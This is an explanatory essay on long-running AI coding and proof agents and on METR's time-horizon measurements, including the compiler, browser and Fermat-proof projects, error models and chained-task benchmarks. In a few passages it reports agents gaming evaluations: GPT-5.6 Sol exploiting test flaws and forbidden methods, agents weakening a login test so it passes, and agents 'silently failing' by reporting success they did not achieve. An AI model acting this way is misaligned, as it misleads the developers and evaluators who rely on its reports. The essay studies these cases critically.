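Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the broader claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic based that estimate, published in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, on ratings from its own models. People still supervised the work. The figure depends heavily on what the rating model classifies as leading.

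An earlier Anthropic experiment took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. However, people had selected the moments, and choosing well at one moment is much easier than running a project for a month.

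### A compiler and a browser built by teams of agents

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested how far agents could get on large projects without step-by-step supervision. At Anthropic, Carlini assigned 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

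In Carlini's very simple harness, a script started a new session whenever an agent finished one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working on the Linux kernel, where all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

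Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault probably lay in those files, so each agent could work on a different bug. No person guided the agents during a session, but Carlini spent most of the project on tests and tools like this one. When new features kept breaking old ones, he also added automatic checks to block such changes.

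At Cursor, Wilson Lin had agents build a web browser called FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes first trying a system of claims like Carlini's, with worse results. Agents forgot to release tasks they had claimed, which kept others waiting, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A looser system fixed the waiting, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin eventually had some agents plan the work and others carry out single tasks, while another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents ran this way for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

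Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, says in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026) that the teams built "a web browser and a C compiler that didn't work". He calls the underlying problem silent failing, in which an agent fails at a task, reports success and carries on, and later work builds on the error. Gorman gives no test results for either program, but other people tested them.

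Carlini reported that the compiler could build a version of Linux that started on three kinds of processor, compile and run the game Doom, and pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini also reported that it relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with every optimisation turned off. Its own tools for the final steps of producing a program were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's.

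Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, found a more serious problem. In an early test someone posted online, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. A mistranslated program runs but does the wrong thing, and the compiler gives no warning. This is close to what Gorman means by silent failing, and it happened in a compiler that passed nearly all its tests.

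Regehr then found individual errors, reduced each to a few lines of code and asked Codex to fix it. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 random programs from each tool. Its basic design was therefore sound enough to repair, which Regehr had not assumed. Random programs use only part of the C language, though, and Regehr expects that more bugs remain. He thinks many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but that developers of professional compilers would not find it useful even as a prototype. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, was generally impressed.

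The browser was in worse shape at first. Two days after Cursor announced it, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that it would not compile. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 recorded changes to the code compiled cleanly either. Anyone who tried to build the browser would have seen the failure.

Within days, Cursor added build instructions and the browser ran. On 19 January, Willison opened Google's home page and his own site in it (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Both were readable, though some buttons and quotation marks were drawn wrongly. Lin then demonstrated the browser on Wikipedia and CNN in an interview for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The pages were usable but slow, and the agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes most web pages interactive,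 because their engine for running it was unfinished.

Lin explained that the agents were allowed to submit code with small errors. Requiring every change to compile would have made them wait for one another, and other agents usually fixed the errors after a few more changes. Lin says the number of errors stayed steady. This fits with what embedding-shapes found, because if there is always a small error somewhere, every version can fail to compile even though each error is soon fixed. The approach may be reasonable while agents are working, but someone has to stop and produce a version that runs before anyone can use the software. Cursor announced the project before publishing such a version.

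Lin never meant the browser for everyday use. Describing it as built "from scratch" was an exaggeration, because the agents used existing software for some of the page layout and, temporarily, for JavaScript. Lin says the instructions did not specify which parts the agents had to write themselves.

The code would also be hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The company sells the tool that produced this score and did not test how well the browser displayed pages. The million lines from Cursor's agents are also poor evidence of how much they achieved. The critic who had first found that the browser would not compile worked with a single agent for three days and produced a basic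 20,000-line browser, which Willison (2026) called very solid.

Gorman's statement was true of the browser when Cursor announced it, but both programs eventually did much of what their builders said. His doubt that agents can do such work reliably without supervision is better supported. It took an outside expert to find basic errors in the compiler that its own tests had missed. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, also worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked, because passing tests make it easy to assume the job is done.

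### A proof that a computer can check

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents had written it over 11 days in August, producing about 13 million lines in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

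The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform whose designers included researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me records which smaller theorems each theorem depends on, so an agent can look up what still needs proving. Each proof has its own file, which lets many agents work without editing the same text.

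According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, but they made mistakes in these checks. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another caught the error by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

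Such a mistake could waste time, but it could not make the final proof wrong. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules of logic and a few basic assumptions, so an agent would get stuck trying to prove the false statement. A compiler's tests, by contrast, cover a tiny fraction of the programs people might give it, so it can pass them all and still mistranslate other programs.

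Someone still had to check that the agents had proved the right theorem and not an easier one, just as someone has to check that an agent hasn't weakened a login test to make it pass. After the run, a separate tool compared the final theorem with a reference statement and checked the whole proof again with Lean's central checking program. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. Comparing one line is much easier than reading 13 million lines, but few software projects can use this method because the requirements for a program such as a web browser don't fit in one line.

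A correct proof can still be poor code. When asked to assess its work two weeks later, Claude reported that about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files were exact copies of statements in other files. Updating to a newer version of Lean and its main library had forced changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% had needed individual repairs. The mathematicians who maintain that library would not accept the code as it stands.

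Anthropic repeated the proof in November with 1,000 agents, a newer model and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the run took 28.7 hours, used about a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The agents used an ordinary shared database in place of Prove2Me. However, they were given 47 proved results from the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove. These supplied much of the proof's outline, so the experiment does not show that the agents could have found it without help.

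Gorman wrote in October that there was no corroborated evidence of agents working reliably over long periods without supervision. The Fermat proof is well-corroborated evidence that agents can complete a very large task, but two successes do not give a success rate, which also depends on the failures. Some early attempts failed, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on one shared machine because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

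## Measuring agents by the length of task they can complete

The compiler, the browser and the Fermat proof were each attempted once, which is not enough to estimate a success rate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimates success rates by giving each agent the same large set of tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day. It uses the results to calculate the agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and their chart of rising horizons became one of the best-known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently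 available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run without help. The agent is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The instructions contain what the solver needs, and a program scores the result.

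METR first times people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. The researchers estimated the human time themselves for 21 tasks that had no timings.

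Next, METR runs the agent on every task several times, about eight in the original study and six since. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, so METR sets a passing threshold based on what people achieved. Software and then human reviewers check the runs for cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

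METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the predicted probability that the agent succeeds is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the agent's record. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in the fit, so nine variants of one problem count as three tasks.

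When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate q:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, makes a convenient example. METR first estimated its horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the model's horizons became roughly 12 hours and 1 hour. At 80% the formula gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), and for this to be a twelfth of h, β must be about 0.56. Putting that value back into the formula gives the rest of the curve:

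| Success rate | Length of task on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 99% | 11 seconds |

Only the first two rows come from METR's estimates, and the others are extrapolated. The uncorrected pair gives about 9 seconds at 99%, so the correction makes little difference to that row.

The agent's 80% horizon of 1 hour is 12 times shorter than its headline 50% horizon of 12 hours, compared with four to six times shorter in the original study. Such a wide gap means that the agent's failures were spread across short and long tasks rather than concentrated in the long ones. A developer who would accept one failure in five could therefore plan on tasks of about an hour.

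### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Someone who leaves an agent working overnight often wants a success rate closer to 99% than 50%. There are good reasons not to believe the 11-second figure for the 99% horizon, which would rule out almost every useful job.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". The curve doesn't explain why agents fail, and it can fit well in the middle, where most of the information is, but badly at the ends. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between their tasks of under a minute, which they had written as a separate set, and the longer ones. A smooth curve can't follow that jump, and 11 seconds falls in the range of the shorter tasks.

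METR also gives practical reasons. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on broken tasks. In a set of 228 tasks, 1% is about two tasks, so if the graders for three tasks wrongly rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score below 99%.

Even the 80% figure depends on the statistical model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Zhao also shows that the curve can't be used to tell whether an agent's risk of failing stays constant as it works.

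METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is reasonable, but a 99% horizon that starts at 11 seconds and doubles every 3.6 months would still take about two and a half years to reach an hour.

### What a 50% success rate means

An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance at each one, or it might always complete the same half. Actual results fall between these extremes. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

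The same pattern holds across METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 83% of agent-task pairs, the agent's repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length and each run were independent.

In another check, Merlet Echavarría calculated the length of task at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao reports that this length was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, an even chance of four successes would require an 84% chance on each run, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. The horizon should then have shrunk by more than the four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the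 original study. It shrank much less, because an agent that succeeds once at a task will probably succeed at it again.

That consistency helps with repeated jobs but not with a new one. The horizon gives the chance of success on a task of that length, but not whether the new task is among the third that GPT-5 always solves or the third it never does.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best publicly available model had a time horizon of about an hour, up from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The later models in their data were above that trend.

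In January 2026, METR expanded the test to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these 50% horizons, among others:

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
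| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

These intervals are very wide, but much of the error is common to all the models. If METR chose tasks that suit AI unusually well for their length, every model's horizon would be too high, while the ratio between two models might be about right. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

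The trend also depends on the tasks. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models being compared hardly changed. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no strict rule for choosing them. The testing software, or harness, matters as well. METR switched to a new one at the same time, and two of the five models it ran on the original tasks in both systems, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one.

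The strongest models then began to succeed at most of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and few of those remained for the strongest models. Without them, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

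A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with its standard harness. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

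On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks solve part of the problem that led to the May warning. However, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the 27-hour figure depends on researchers' guesses about how long people would need. The 2025 figure of about an hour also comes from a different set of tasks, so although horizons have clearly grown a great deal, saying they are 27 times longer would be too precise.

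### Clean tasks and work that needs judgment

The most common objection to the chart is that its tasks are too clearly defined. At work, people have to find out what a colleague meant, notice when a requirement has changed and decide when something is good enough. METR's original tasks include little of this, because each one has to be clear enough for someone without background knowledge to attempt and for a program to score.

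METR accepts much of the objection. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, they were improving at about the same rate on the more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This answers critics who doubt that progress extends to messier work, but a model could improve just as quickly on such work and still be years behind on it.

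A program could score even the messier half of the tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's.

The November 2026 tests also included some tasks that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. According to Faisal, every model's test designs were rated "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline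 above the bar". METR has only a few such tasks and cannot yet plot a trend for them as it does for software.

The gap may come partly from training, which works best where a program can check the result. It also means that the 27-hour figure applies to work such as making a program run faster without changing its output, but not to deciding which program the company should build.

Outside software, human time may not be a sensible scale, because a time horizon does not mean much if a task's length barely predicts whether an agent will succeed. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. But Nguyen and Fithian note that on questions about videos, METR's researchers found little relation between how long people took and how often models succeeded.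 Mertens and colleagues later found only a weak relation across a broad range of paid work.

### Too few long tasks

A few tasks can greatly affect a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post criticizing the first version of the test, notes that the test had only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that the model may have failed these because Anthropic had been cautious about teaching it to break into computers. Another company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, even if the model became no better at ordinary programming.

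METR responded by adding tasks. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31, one fewer than before. Timing people is expensive, since a single attempt at a 30-hour task takes a specialist most of a working week, and several people have to try it because some will fail. As agents take on longer tasks, METR will probably have to rely even more on estimated times.

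### Whose working time?

METR times skilled people who have never seen the task before. A developer who has maintained a program for years may know at once which file contains a bug, while a contractor has to read the code first. Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of real changes to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

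If the same ratio held for Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. This conversion is rough because the set was small and the ratio surely varies between projects. METR says to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs in their normal job. A developer's estimate based on their own experience is therefore not directly comparable with a published horizon.

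METR also averages only the successful human attempts. If three people try a task and two give up, its human time comes from the one who finished, who may be unusually fast. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the estimated human times, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another.

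The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so errors in human timing do not explain the growth. A possible exception is if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that could rise more steeply at some task lengths than at others. Their fullest model also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed related tasks to be hard or easy together.

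Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rose with task length, close to the straight line that METR assumes. But tasks that take a person about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take about 2 minutes. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

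Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by fitting them to some task families and predicting results on the others. Both models did better than the simple formula on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. Alexander Barry, in work for METR published in March 2026, had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because he fitted a separate curve to each system, which left much less data for each curve.

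The flat stretch mostly affects the early history. Part of the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour came from crossing it, so the chart makes progress in those two years look larger than it was. Since then, horizons have grown from one hour to many, in a range where longer tasks are also harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, their chart looked almost identical to METR's.

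The researchers warn that task difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond the roughly 30 hours that the 228 tasks cover. If tasks of 30 and 90 hours were about equally hard for agents, a small improvement in the model could triple the time horizon. If difficulty rose sharply over that range instead, the horizon might stall even as models continued to improve.

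## How errors accumulate over long work

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. One wrong step ruins the task, so the probability of finishing correctly is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
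| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would look dependable over a few steps, but it would fail almost two-thirds of 100-step tasks.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. In this example, a single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

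### Catching and fixing errors

A wrong step often does no lasting harm. In the login repair, for example, the agent corrected its missing bracket as soon as the harness rejected the edit. If an agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing correctly becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Success per step | Errors fixed | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
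|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | half | 60% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 95% | nine in ten | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | half | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | half | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | nine in ten | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors is as good as making a tenth as many. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes nine-tenths of its errors succeeds 61% of the time, while one that gets 99% right but fixes no errors succeeds 37% of the time.

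The formula treats all errors alike, but agents fix some kinds far more often than others. A missing bracket produces an error message at once, whereas a weakened login test passes, so the agent has no reason to look at it again. The errors left at the end of a long task will therefore mostly be ones that nothing flagged.

### Ord's half-life model

The model also needs a definition of a step, and there is no natural one. The login repair could count as one request, nine replies from the model or several thousand tokens. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring work in human time. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

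(1/2)^(t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The half-life is the same as METR's 50% horizon. It doesn't matter whether one divides an hour of work into six parts or sixty, because the result depends only on the total. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

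The model predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, (1/2)^(t/h) must equal 0.8, which gives

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord tested the 80% prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, and found it roughly right. The prediction fits later models much less well. The table adds Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 figures are the first published estimates, taken from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the Opus 4.6 figures are METR's corrected estimates.

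| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | just over 1 hour |

These estimates are noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also comes from how METR fits its logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten all of it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and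 the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours.

Errors in the human times also widen the gap. METR tried to correct for these errors, using several curves and either including or leaving out the public tasks. In the resulting estimates, the 80% horizon is between 17% and 23% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to Ord's prediction of 32% but still below it.

Ord has since dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which the extra parameter κ lets the risk of failure change during a task. Ord's original curve is the special case where κ equals 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, which would mean that the risk falls over time. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people about 0.37. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, much nearer to the recent estimates. Ord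 accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so nobody can tell which gives the right horizons for very high success rates.

The data don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the same pattern appears if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a test and ten hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failing within each task. Across the whole test, its 50% horizon is about 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, a quarter as long. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao has since proved that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted can rule out a risk that rises during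 a task.

A constant failure rate per minute also conflicts with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Under Ord's model, an agent that completes 95% of 2-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for explaining why two days of work are harder than one, but it isn't accurate enough for a developer to use when deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

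### When one error makes the next more likely

All these models treat an agent's mistakes as independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, so that they only had to carry out the steps. The language models still failed when simple tasks became long enough, partly because of their limited ability to handle long prompts. They also became more likely to make a mistake when the prompt contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so a history full of errors may make another error a more likely continuation.

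Similarly, SWE-agent's edits were much less likely to succeed after one rejection. This doesn't prove self-conditioning, because difficult edits are more likely both to be rejected once and to fail in the end.

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning before answering reduced it and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single reply. Coding agents now generally run on models that reason this way, so errors in the prompt probably do less damage than they did in 2025.

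Longer tasks can still make reasoning models less accurate, however. Zhao ran four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, using tasks in which a program could check every step. Each experiment compared two versions of a task, one with twice as many steps as the other. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when they were given the longer version. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists they had to read. Since p can fall as n grows, this is a problem for pⁿ and for the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

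A harness can limit both problems by starting a new conversation for each part of a job. This keeps the prompt short and free of earlier mistakes, but a coding agent's mistakes remain in the code.

### Twenty requests on one codebase

Time horizons don't cover a series of separate jobs. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A developer's requests to a coding agent fall between a single long task and a series of separate jobs, because each request is its own job but builds on the code from earlier ones.

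In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how agents handle such a series. They turned 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into chains of 20 requests each. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point in the history. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, worked on the code left by the previous request, and submitted its change when it thought it had finished. The developers' tests, which the agent never saw, then graded the code. Nobody told the agent the result or that it was working on a chain.

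Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The paper's main comparison is between the 95% of requests that agents completed singly and the 51% of chains that they completed, but "completed" has several meanings:

| What counts as completed | Average or range across models |
|---|---|
| One request, starting from code known to be correct | 95% |
| One request within a chain, graded when submitted | 66% to 84% |
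| A chain, if the final code passes all the hidden tests | 51% |
| A chain, if every request also passed when submitted and nothing broke along the way | 39% |

The simple model applies to the last row. If an agent completes 95% of single requests, it should complete 20 in a row 36% of the time, which is close to the measured 39%. Cuadron and Gupta also calculated that new failures arose at 3% to 6% of requests throughout the chains. At those rates, an agent would complete all 20 requests between 29% and 54% of the time. Under this strict rule, the ten models scored between 27.5% and 55.8%.

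Most of the drop from 95% therefore needs no special explanation. A chain fails the strict rule at its first mistake, so any harm to later requests can't lower that score further. It can lower the 51% score, which depends only on the final code. An agent can break something at request 5, repair it at request 12 and still complete the chain. Such repairs account for the 10 to 15 points between each model's two scores, but agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

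The failures were also concentrated in certain chains. If each attempt at a chain succeeded at random at the model's average rate, every model would complete more than 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts, but the actual average was 71%. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by none of the ten models, and another 16% were completed by all of them. Rerunning a whole chain therefore helps less than one would expect from the average success rates.

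The researchers then looked at how success on the next request depended on the number of earlier requests that were still failing. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
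| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
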